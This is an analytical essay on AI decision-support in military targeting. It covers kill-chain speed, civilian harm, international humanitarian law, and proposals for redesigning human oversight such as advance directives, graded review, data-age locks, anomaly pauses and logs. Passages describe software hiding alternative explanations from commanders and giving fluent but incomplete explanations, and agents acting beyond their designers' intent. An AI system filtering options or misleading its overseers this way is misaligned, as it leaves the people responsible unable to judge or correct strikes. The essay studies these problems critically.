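- Catching swapped targets. A surveillance team can follow a fighter's car, then unknowingly switch to a civilian's. Software could warn that the vehicle on the screen is a different one.
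- Recognising protected symbols. Military sensors often work in infrared, where a red cross or red crescent is hard to see. The symbol does not prove that a building is protected, but an alert would make somebody check. Australian forces have tried this in field experiments.

Lewis and Ilachinski apply these ideas to the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The US announced that it had hit a suicide bomber's car, but the driver was an aid worker, and the strike also killed members of a family in a courtyard. An alert about people near the car might have given decision-makers a reason to pause. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's premises that day, and software with better information about civilian life in the city might have shown that the stop was innocent.

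These tools need to work quickly because an alert has to arrive before the missile lands, but their purpose is often to delay or stop a strike. The same study recommends "tactical patience", which means taking extra time to verify a target when the situation allows. In one of its examples, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to fire, so they moved to get a better view and saw that they were children. Lewis and Ilachinski also warn that forces can fail to notice civilians when they compress the steps before an attack.

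More caution does not always reduce harm to civilians. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots after a few had harmed civilians. Civilian harm then rose overall because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn approaching drivers.

Supporters can reply that a fast chain gives commanders time to wait, as with the 10 spare minutes in the launcher example. I think this is the best version of the case for speed, but it depends on commanders using the spare time to look again rather than to attack something else. Walker said that ASGARD had cut a planning cycle for an army corps from 72 hours to one, and joked about not knowing what the staff would do with the other 71. Walker also said it would let a corps strike up to ten times as many targets in a day, limited only by ammunition. If 2 strikes in every 100 are mistaken, a force that goes from 100 strikes to 1,000 makes 20 mistakes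 instead of 2. To keep mistakes at 2, it would have to cut its error rate by 90%.

Devitt (2022), a critic concerned mainly with what machine-assisted decision systems do to their operators, agrees that well-designed ones could make it easier to protect civilians. But if engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on protected buildings, the software will be better at finding targets than at recognising those buildings. Lewis and Ilachinski saw no militaries choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

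### Speed as policy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January with a section headed "Speed Wins". In it, the department instructs officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

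Much of the memo is about how fast the military adopts software, rather than how fast it decides on strikes. It calls for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and for updates to arrive faster than an enemy can adapt. It lists delays in testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

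A reasonable argument for adopting new AI models quickly is that they improve fast, so a staff with last year's model may make mistakes that a newer one would avoid. But the need to hit a launcher within 15 minutes is, if anything, a reason to test the software more beforehand, since the people using it will have less time to catch its errors. The memo does not estimate either of the risks it compares. Its argument relies on the idea of a race with other countries, and its unclassified text does not mention civilian casualties.

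In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven projects. It uses AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Under the January memo, the project covers work ranging from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply technology for it, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners.

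The Pentagon promises rigorous testing and says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. That makes it decision support, like Maven. But MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among the system's first uses, so the agents will probably influence which targets a commander considers.

American allies are pursuing the same aim. NATO completed the purchase of its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. The alliance's communications agency lists "accelerated decision-making" among the benefits in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025). By August NATO had deployed the system across Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations, and the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) was training staff to use it in exercises.

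Britain tested a prototype of ASGARD in Estonia in May 2025. The Ministry of Defence presented it as part of a plan to make the army ten times as lethal within ten years. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reported that the ministry chose 26 companies in January 2026 to compete for work on the "Decide" step. It also reported critics' warnings that faster targeting would kill more civilians. ASGARD has since received targets from a ground robot in Kenya, and the robot's maker says this made the process ten times faster (West, 2026, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network*).

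### Which claims can be tested

Most of the case for speed consists of factual claims that can be tested. Researchers can record how long launchers stay in place, how long the kill chain takes and how many strikes arrive in time. They can give the same reports to two staffs, only one of which has software, and count how many decisions each finishes and how many are correct. The US Air Force has already run experiments comparing machine and human planners. In an exercise, an opposing force could hunt for a large headquarters and a small one, then cut the network to see which still functions.

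The civilian alerts could first run on recordings of past strikes. False alarms would matter as much as missed civilians, because people start to ignore alerts that keep interrupting them. Devitt recalls that before a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the company had turned down the car's safety settings because they distracted its drivers.

In a real war, a military can track both the number of civilians harmed and the share of strikes that harm them. The Center for Naval Analyses did this every month for the coalition in Afghanistan. When the rates for several types of operation worsened in January 2011, it alerted the headquarters, which changed how it ran those operations, and the rates came back down. A military could use measurements like these to estimate how much risk comes with moving fast and how much with moving slowly, but its government would still have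 to judge how much danger to civilians it should accept to protect its own troops.

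## The case that speed removes human judgement

In spring 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Critics of systems like Maven mostly accept that a person approves each strike, but they argue that when there are many strikes and little time, approval can become a formality in which that person decides very little. Judging that claim requires some idea of what makes a person responsible for a decision.

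### Three conditions for responsibility

Devitt holds that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they know the situation, are free to decide and are able to act. On this account, a person who had the wrong information is not to blame unless they chose not to find out.

Suppose an officer has 30 seconds to approve a strike on a launcher that software has found beside a farm. The officer sees a yellow box, reads its label and presses the button.

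Haste most obviously limits what the officer knows about the situation. Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish three levels of awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. In 30 seconds the officer can perceive something shaped like a launcher, but it takes longer to work out whether it is a lorry loaded with pipes, or whether the farm workers will be back before the shells land.

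The officer is also unlikely to notice that the label is unreliable. Devitt recalls a model from the covid-19 pandemic that learned from scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. The sickest were more likely to be lying down, so the model learned to predict serious illness from a patient's position. A doctor might discover this by studying many of the model's mistakes, but not by glancing at one result.

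Stewart and Hinds (2023) warn in *Algorithms of war* that errors can also build up when one program feeds another. The officer sees only the final output. If three linked programs are each right 95% of the time, that output is right only about 86% of the time, assuming their errors are independent and any one error spoils the result.

Freedom to decide is harder to assess, since nobody forces the officer to approve. Devitt worries about software that steers people towards agreement. Large language models explain their recommendations fluently, but the explanations can be incomplete. An officer who disagrees and lacks time to investigate has to either accept the recommendation without understanding it or reject it and risk a worse choice.

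Even an officer who suspects a mistake needs a way to act on the suspicion, such as sending the drone round again or ringing a unit nearby. The Uber crash in Arizona, which Devitt uses to discuss accountability, shows how little time there can be to act. The car's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the driver grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The machine was not the only reason for the lack of time, because the driver had been looking at a phone and could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But the year before, Uber had cut each car's crew from two people to one, which removed the person who might have noticed that the driver had stopped looking. Armies that want smaller headquarters could make the same mistake.

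Devitt's argument is mostly conceptual, and she does not measure how often haste prevents these conditions from being met. She suggests that researchers could find out by taking operators back through a decision and asking at which points they felt capable, responsible and free to apply their own considerations, alongside existing tests of what they knew. This could show a military where its procedures leave people no room to think. But the interviews would depend on people's insight into their own behaviour, and an officer who approved everything without thought might sincerely remember making each decision.

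### Options that never reach the commander

A commander with enough time can still decide very little if software has already removed the alternatives. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, describes aircraft with only minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights a single building. The commander can approve the strike or refuse it, but cannot compare that building with others or see other explanations of what is inside. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this the "triage trap".

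Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A commander with automation bias sees several possible targets and picks the wrong one because the machine recommended it. In the triage trap, the other targets never appear on the screen. Training people to be sceptical may help with automation bias, but a commander who is sceptical about one building still doesn't know what the software left out.

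Suppose software produces three explanations for a walled compound with many cars outside: a militia headquarters (60% likely), a clinic (30%) or a wedding (10%). If the screen shows only "militia headquarters", the commander won't know that the software estimated a 40% chance that the people inside are civilians. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, even if this slows the decision.

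Talbert once played on the enemy side in a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's security cameras. The system failed to track a role-player who left by a side exit, head lowered and wearing a simple disguise, and it ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the person's uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration rather than proof. The analyst could correct the mistake because the footage still existed and there was time to watch it, but reviewing footage after a strike would be too late to help.

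Players in CSBA's mosaic wargames could choose only among plans that the planning software had already selected. This restriction was meant to keep commanders from falling back on predictable habits.

Human staffs also filter what reaches the commander. A junior paratrooper watching drone video does not report every odd shape under the trees, and staff officers may present a single recommendation. The commander can at least ask them what else they considered. Engineers could make software keep its rejected options so that a commander could check them too, but someone would still need time to do so. Talbert blames institutions more than software for the trap, because institutions decide whether to reward officers who stop and think or treat them as an obstacle.

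Talbert also accepts that machines may need to act faster than people against incoming missiles or swarms of drones. Talbert's main concern is deliberate strikes, where questions of law and escalation matter most and a delay of a few minutes is less likely to be fatal.

### Precautions and proportionality

The legal argument rests on rules in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers these rules customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

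The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* argues that people have to make these legal judgements themselves. A program may estimate how many civilians an attack will kill, as programs in some armed forces already do, but the person using it has to decide whether the attack is lawful. The ICRC calls someone who attacks solely on the basis of the program's output "a human rubber stamp".

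Proportionality is particularly hard to judge in a hurry. Suppose shelling the launcher would probably kill two farm workers. Software can supply that estimate, but the commander has to judge whether two deaths are excessive given the rockets the launcher might fire that night, and whether a smaller weapon or an hour's wait would spare the workers. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on legal scholars including Jessica Dorsey and Taylor Kate Woodcock to argue that statistics cannot replace this judgement.

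Stewart and Hinds, who advise the ICRC on military and legal matters, say that extra time lets people see more, understand more and develop more options. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the head of Central Command said that his forces had lacked "the luxury of time to develop pattern of life", meaning a picture of who comes and goes in an area, and when. Stewart and Hinds point out that nobody can speed up this observation, because it takes as long as civilians take to go about their day. Old video of Kabul would not have helped much, since the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

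Staffs come to understand a situation by planning for it. A commander who receives a finished plan from software may know less about the area than one whose staff spent a day arguing over the plan. With more time, the commander can also warn residents, bring up other units or decide not to use force at all.

This challenges the idea that faster software gives commanders spare minutes to be careful. Stewart and Hinds think this idea oversimplifies targeting, because people need time throughout the process, not only right before they fire. Their objection is stronger for some tools than others. Software that searches thousands of hours of video probably reduces a staff's understanding very little, while software that writes the plan replaces work the staff would have learned from. In the launcher example, a commander can use ten spare minutes to see who is in the clearing now, but not to learn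 who usually works there in the afternoon.

Armies can answer that the law requires only "feasible" precautions, and that less is feasible when time is short. Human Rights Watch replies that an attacker cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. On this reading, an attacker could make a quicker check because a launcher is about to drive away, but not because its own headquarters decided to strike 1,000 targets in a day. Human Rights Watch cites legal scholarship for this view rather than a court ruling. The distinction may also be hard to apply. A commander might want to strike 1,000 targets quickly because some of them hold missiles that the enemy will fire tomorrow.

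American law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI, as Lyngaas reports. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapons, but at a hearing in May 2026 Republican senator Joni Ernst said the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, agreed that it "absolutely needs updating". But his examples were mine-hunting machines and interceptors in space, which suggests he wanted the directive to allow more autonomy.

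### Minutes per target

Human Rights Watch wants militaries to keep the speed and scale of these systems within "the cognitive capacities of users". Simple arithmetic helps show when the systems would exceed those capacities.

Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*, relaying other reports, puts the number of targets that Maven helped identify and prioritise in Iran at over 1,000 in roughly 24 hours. Gadget Review is not a strong source for a military statistic, so the figure is best taken as a rough guide to scale. If ten people each work a 12-hour shift checking 1,000 targets, they have

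10 × 12 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2 minutes per target.

The ten reviewers and the length of their shifts are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes that they have no other duties and take no meal breaks. If two of them have to check every target, each reviewer can spend only 3.6 minutes on it.

A reviewer with 7.2 minutes could compare a target with a recent image and a list of protected buildings. That may be enough time for an air base that analysts have studied for years, but it is too short to watch a house until the family comes home.

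The second calculation concerns machine proposals, most of which might never lead to a strike. Assume that software makes 6,000 an hour, a number chosen purely for illustration. The reading speed comes from Gaza, where Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated by a program called Lavender, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine that Human Rights Watch cites. At that speed, an hour's proposals would take

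6,000 × 20 seconds = 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours.

A military would need 34 people reading without a break just to keep up. Ten people would have six seconds for each proposal.

Militaries can add reviewers, but the amount of material may grow faster. In written testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reported a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in the AI data they consumed each day. The average per user had therefore doubled. Users did not necessarily make twice as many decisions, and some of the extra data may have improved the decisions they made.

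### What the advocates' reply answers

Supporters can say that nobody needs to read all 6,000 proposals. Many would be duplicates or involve objects that no commander intends to attack. If software passes on only the best 100 each hour, ten reviewers have six minutes per proposal.

Reviewers can also spend more time on difficult targets than on easy ones. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 daily targets are familiar military sites that need only two minutes each. Reviewing them takes 1,800 of the 7,200 minutes available, which leaves 54 minutes for each of the other 100. The staff could then check the difficult targets far more thoroughly than the average of 7.2 minutes suggests.

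This deals with the arithmetic, but only by relying on software to choose the 100 proposals or to sort the easy targets from the hard ones, which could lead to the triage trap. If the software discards a real launcher, the force loses a chance to hit it. If it puts a clinic among the 900 familiar military sites, a reviewer has two minutes to notice the error. Staff could recheck a random sample of the software's choices to estimate how often it makes mistakes, but that would not protect a clinic outside the sample.

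Supporters also point out that people make terrible mistakes without AI. American forces misidentified the hospital in Kunduz and the aid worker's car in Kabul. If a staff with software made fewer such mistakes than a staff without it, refusing the software would lead to more deaths. Critics need to make that comparison, but neither Devitt nor Talbert does. Still, the Kabul commander blamed a lack of time, so that strike is also evidence against haste.

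A lower error rate would not fully meet the legal objection, because the person approving a strike might still not know whether the software was right about that target. But the ICRC thinks careful use of the software could give people better information and help them obey the law, and it does not object to the software itself. Its position is therefore fairly close to that of supporters who want AI to inform human judgement, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how much time people need to use the information.

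Stanley told Congress that the Maven team builds tools that "amplify human judgment". He cited a drop from weeks to hours in the time Central Command needed to synchronise targeting. This is evidence that the work became faster, but to show that judgement had improved, the Pentagon would also need to show that people using Maven caught more mistakes or made better choices.

### The September 2026 hearing

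Some critics want to stop the use of these systems altogether. In June 2026, more than 200 groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in military kill chains and rejected the claim that a "human in the loop" was an adequate safeguard, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). In their text, Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), they ask technology companies and governments to stop supplying such systems. Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until rules are in place. The joint statement's wording seems broad enough to cover software that warns of civilians near a target, since it would also be part of the kill chain. A halt could therefore remove some of the tools most likely to protect civilians.

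These concerns reached Congress on 16 September, when the House of Representatives' human rights commission held a hearing in Washington. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as reported by Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The official hearing page, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses:

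- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston

Representatives James McGovern and Chris Smith, the commission's co-chairs, hosted the hearing. The record includes the joint statement and the ICRC's submission. The witness list includes no Pentagon officials or representatives of the companies that make the software, so the people best placed to defend these systems did not testify.

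A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with concerns that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). Some Democrats in Congress had already asked whether AI was partly to blame for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February.

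## The case for redesigning oversight instead of slowing down

Some writers accept much of the critics' diagnosis but do not want to halt or slow these systems. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, concedes that Western militaries cannot both keep their present model of human oversight and target at machine speed, but wants them to redesign oversight rather than abandon it.

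On this view, a force that only tries to be fast may just make mistakes sooner, such as attacking the wrong building. But requiring a person to approve every step may do little to prevent those mistakes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that the phrase "human in the loop" gives a false sense of security.

### Options instead of speed

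In a 2021 study of decision-centric warfare, the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, proposed a different goal for commanders: an "optionality advantage", which means keeping more options open than the enemy has. The study contrasts this with what it calls forecast-centric planning, in which a staff works out which course of action is most likely to succeed, adopts it promptly and releases the remaining units for other missions. That approach is efficient, but each early commitment leaves the commander with fewer choices later.

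Suppose a commander has twelve drones and one night to destroy a rocket launcher. Sending all twelve has a 60% chance of success. Sending six has a 50% chance and leaves six for another try. A staff that picks the best forecast sends all twelve. But if the second try also has a 50% chance, the divided force succeeds with probability

1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%.

Even if the first attack alerts the enemy, dividing the force is better as long as the second attack has more than a 20% chance of success. The commander can also cancel the second attack if they learn that the launcher is a decoy or that a family is sheltering beside it. Speed matters most when options are about to expire. If the launcher will drive off before a second attack is possible, sending all twelve in the first is better.

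The institute suggests several ways to keep options open, such as hiding some units until they are needed and holding cheap ones in reserve. Software could also compare a new problem with similar past ones, which is quicker than starting from scratch, and commanders could use the time saved to put off decisions that would limit their later choices. The chance to delay such decisions is a better reason to want fast software than firing sooner. The institute complained that the Pentagon was designing CJADC2, its project to link all the services, to deliver firepower efficiently rather than to keep options open.

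The strategy is meant to beat an enemy, and it only sometimes helps civilians. Waiting can protect them, but the institute also wants to narrow the enemy's options by mounting many actions at once and deciding faster, which would give reviewers more to check in less time. An enemy could also let feints succeed so that the software learns to recommend bad plans. The institute found that the staffs of America's major commands lacked the organisation and processes to assemble forces in the varied ways the strategy requires.

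### Limits set in advance

An officer with 30 seconds to approve a strike can hardly meet Devitt's three conditions for responsibility: knowing the situation, being free to decide and being able to act. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests meeting them before the operation starts, through a signed "advance control directive" that sets out what an autonomous system may do while nobody is supervising it.

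A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing it down if the real system acts too fast for people to follow and speeding it up if the system spends weeks crossing an ocean. The directive would then list the permitted missions, the terrain and weather it covers, the legal obligations, the risks the commander accepts, and which behaviour the manufacturer and the commander are each responsible for. The commander would sign it, and Devitt suggests that higher-ranking officers should understand it and accept ultimate responsibility.

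For example, a directive might let a group of drones attack rocket launchers in one stretch of forest between midnight and 4 a.m., provided there is no building within 500 metres. The drones would compare what their sensors detect with the baseline data and scenarios in the directive, then choose among the actions it allows. They would record their actions and hand over the record once they were back in contact. Since nobody would approve the individual strikes, these drones would be autonomous weapons.

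Devitt borrowed the idea from medicine, where patients write advance care directives to refuse treatments they may later be too ill to discuss. She admits there is ample evidence that these documents fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover everything that might happen. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will keep to its instructions. But that reliability is a drawback if the situation has changed since the commander signed the directive. She herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

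Advance control directives are still only a proposal, but militaries have used simpler preset limits for decades. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can switch to automatic when too many missiles are coming in. Another kind of weapon, the radar-seeking missile, homes in on a radar after launch with no human control, and Horowitz pointed out that the radar could be on top of a school.

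Even narrow limits can fail. In 2003, Patriot air defence crews trusted the system's automated threat classifications over contradictory human observations, and this contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft, according to War on the Rocks (2026).

### Is it still a judgement about this target?

A commander who signs a directive on Monday is judging a type of target. That judgment also covers the launcher that the drones attack on Thursday only if targets of that type are similar enough. Missiles heading for a warship are much alike, and they carry no civilians. Houses used by militia leaders differ in who else lives there and who is visiting, and the law requires a judgment for each attack about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. A directive for houses would require that judgment before anyone knew who would be inside.

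*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, by the AI auditing company BABL AI, rejects relying on human judgement made in advance when agents are built on large language models. Such agents pursue goals and keep updating their memory, so the designer's or commander's intentions do not fully explain what the agents do. The objection is weaker for a gun with fixed rules. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

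A military could narrow the gap by making directives smaller. One that covers a single forest for four hours is much closer to a judgement about a particular target than one that covers a province for a month. But a staff that must rewrite directives every four hours is under time pressure again, and commanders might then ask for broader ones. Devitt adds a condition from medical law, where consent counts for little if the patient was misinformed. By the same logic, a commander shown only favourable test results has not really authorised anything.

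### Breaking under surprise

Limits set in advance depend on foresight, which Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) argue is bound to fail in war. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, they warn of a "fragility trap", in which software handles familiar situations quickly and well, so a military hands it more decisions. Its performance keeps improving until something happens that was missing from its training data.

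They illustrate this with a program that sorts enemy behaviour into groups, such as "probable attack", by placing each new event in the group it most resembles. If the enemy does something entirely new, the program may still give it a familiar label, and a system tuned for speed acts on that label before anyone objects. Retraining often does not help if the new data have the same gaps. There are no data on future wars, so engineers have to invent some, and they build in their own military's assumptions about how the enemy will fight.

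Simpson and colleagues compare the danger to stock market "flash crashes", in which trading programs reacted to one another too fast for people to intervene. Two armed forces with highly automated command could start a war by accident in the same way. The comparison fits decisions to start or escalate a war better than a single strike on a launcher, and it doesn't show how likely such a war is.

The proposed remedy is to make command "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that get stronger under stress. A headquarters would give itself small shocks and prepare for worse ones. It might cut its own network during an exercise, feed its planning software false reports and record what broke. This sounds sensible and would help staff as well as software, but a military can learn only from shocks it survives, and it cannot experiment with real strikes. It would have to rely on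 exercises and simulations, whose designers may share the blind spots that the shocks are meant to expose. The proposal is conceptual and has not been tried.

### Review matched to the stakes

Simpson and colleagues also want to divide decisions between people and machines according to the consequences of error and the need for speed. Against incoming hypersonic missiles, doing nothing may be so dangerous that full machine control is worth the risk. A decision to launch such missiles needs an understanding of the context more than it needs speed. Applied to the weapons in this debate, the principle might look like this:

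| Decision | Time available | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile heading for a ship | Seconds | The machine fires within preset limits, and the crew can stop it |
| Shell a launcher in open country | Minutes | One trained reviewer checks a new image |
| Bomb a building in a town | Hours or days | Two people review it separately, see competing explanations and get legal and political advice |

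*Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, ties oversight to how much the machine does on its own. It recommends fixed points for intervention and compulsory review cycles for systems that carry out limited tasks under supervision. When a system selects its own actions, human authority moves to the people who design and authorise it. The institute warns that users may defer to such a system because it seems reliable, and that responsibility may be spread across everyone involved in its life cycle.

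Adding reviewers doesn't help if they are as rushed as everyone else. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that human oversight becomes less effective at correcting errors in a crisis, when decisions are urgent and information is incomplete. The higher grades of review therefore have to allow more time, which does slow a force's most serious decisions. If a militia leader will be in a house for only ten minutes and a proper review takes an hour, the reviewers have to let the leader go.

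Someone also has to assign the grades. Planners could base them on facts that do not depend on the software's label, such as whether the target is a building and whether it stands in a town, so that a mislabelled clinic does not get the quick check. That would be safer, but in a city nearly every target would need the slowest review, and commanders would want exceptions. Militaries already use the lowest grade in automated air defence, but the graded schemes are still proposals.

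### Old data and automatic pauses

A system could block a strike when its information is out of date. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) names outdated and unverified data among the causes of disastrous strikes, and says the bombing of the school in Minab reinforces the danger of acting quickly on faulty intelligence. A simple version of the check would attach the date and time of the original observation to every image and report, and keep the approval button locked if the observation was too old. The limit might be five minutes for a lorry and several weeks for a bridge.

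The software would have to track when the original observation was made, because a database entry saved yesterday may rest on a ten-year-old photograph. A new photograph can also mislead, since a barracks that has become a school may look much the same from above. Devitt's drones would make a similar check by comparing live sensor data with a baseline, but that is also untested.

Testing should determine the limits. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for assessing whether these systems are fit for purpose in the conditions where people actually use them. For example, a five-minute limit that works in an exercise may be useless if jamming delays every video feed by six minutes.

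Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024), in *War Elephants*, propose pauses for situations that nobody foresaw. They work for a defence contractor and a US Marine Corps laboratory. *War Elephants* compares AI weapons to the elephants of ancient armies, which fought well until something unfamiliar happened. At the siege of Megara in 266 BC, the defenders set fire to pigs covered in tar and drove them at the attackers' elephants, which panicked and fled.

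Feldman and colleagues want to divide the oversight of AI weapons between two groups, much as a war elephant had a handler, called a mahout, as well as soldiers fighting from its back. Soldiers would supervise the weapons, while separate operators would watch the AI models for signs of confusion and could switch to another model or turn the AI off. If many models showed the same anomaly at once, the weapons would disengage. A simpler program with fixed rules would take over if the AI behaved badly or went too long without supervision, and might withdraw the weapons.

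This scheme, which exists only on paper, requires less foresight than a directive does, because nobody has to predict the burning pigs. But the detector reacts only to inputs it classifies as unusual, so a wedding that closely resembles a militia meeting may not trigger a pause. A pause that protects civilians could also endanger the troops relying on the weapon, because an enemy who learns what triggers it could set one off just before attacking. When jamming cuts off the human operators, Feldman and colleagues would hand supervision to another AI trained to imitate the operators, which can provide only what they call "a semblance of human oversight". They also suggest that models with unrestricted targeting might be desirable in very special conditions, under direct human control.

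### Logs

A military needs logs to count its errors and tell whether new software has reduced them, although logs cannot help the people a mistaken strike has already killed. A useful log would record what the officer saw, what the software left out, how old the data were and how long the review took. It could also protect an officer from being blamed for something the screen never showed.

Devitt notes that Australian policy on control of weapons requires an auditable trail of decisions. American practice looks weaker. According to Hehir, when the Department of War was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. A log of which software was running would have shown whether it was.

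Explaining why the software made a recommendation is harder. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and military ethicist, told the September hearing that small changes in the inputs to a statistical AI system can produce very different results, and that a complex system's reasoning can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards. Reviewing the logs also takes staff. Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that funding for a platform for managing civilian-harm data had ended, staff had left or been reassigned, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

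### A headquarters built to ask questions

All these designs need people with the time and knowledge to set limits and challenge the software. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), a War on the Rocks article, recommends smaller headquarters that keep most of their experienced officers, who would do this work.

The case for redesigning oversight begins with the running estimate, a staff section's constantly updated view of its part of the operation. An intelligence section might keep one on enemy strength and a logistics section one on fuel. Each new specialty, such as cyber or space, adds another estimate to reconcile with the rest. The Army has found that commanders often leave briefings without what they need to decide, because staffs give them raw data instead of analysis. If software kept the estimates current, officers could spend their time looking for hidden assumptions,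 and the commander would still decide how much risk to accept.

Richards and Arrington caution that checking a polished plan is a different mental task from building one, and that as models improve, persuasive reasoning may hide a weak assumption more effectively. Automating junior work may also leave a headquarters with nobody qualified for the senior work a decade later, because officers learn to challenge estimates partly by spending years producing them. The headquarters could keep some manual planning as training, but it would give up some of the savings.

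One proposal is for the Pentagon to designate a headquarters as a test site. The Air Force tested planning software for two weeks at Nellis Air Force Base, but it used carefully prepared data, and a software trial does not show whether a smaller staff can cope when data are missing or false. A pilot headquarters could test that by cutting off its network and removing a few key officers midway through an exercise.

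### What allies would have to agree

Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgements humans will still make before they fully integrate these systems. British targeting doctrine offers a starting point. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. Suppose intelligence shows that a commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths is in a crowded district. A strike may be lawful and still turn local people against the coalition, or anger a government whose help it needs to end the war.

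No fixed rule answers the "should we" question, so it is better left to a person than to an advance directive. A machine could still help by finding similar past strikes and what followed. Summers wants the technology that speeds up the kill chain to improve oversight too, and thinks good oversight is a strategic advantage because the alliance depends on its legitimacy. That is plausible for a long war with many partners, but a brigade under rocket fire may care more about the immediate threat.

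Allies do not yet use the same words for human oversight. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain officially requires "appropriate human oversight", NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the American directive refers to appropriate levels of human judgement. Each phrase leaves "appropriate" to be decided case by case, so allies could agree on all three and still disagree about a particular strike.

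*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) describes what could happen when two such allies share an autonomous kill chain. One country's drone finds a target, the other's missile is in range, and only one of their governments would allow the machine to fire. Oktenli wants each country to declare its threshold beforehand in a form that software can read. The software could then apply the stricter threshold, though a country with loose limits might respond by leaving its cautious allies out of the chain. Limits on distance or target type are easy to write as code, but the judgment about whether to strike is not.

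Governments may also lower their standards before they reach an agreement. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating whether to relax similar limits. An agreement reached after such changes would leave fewer judgements to people than one reached now.

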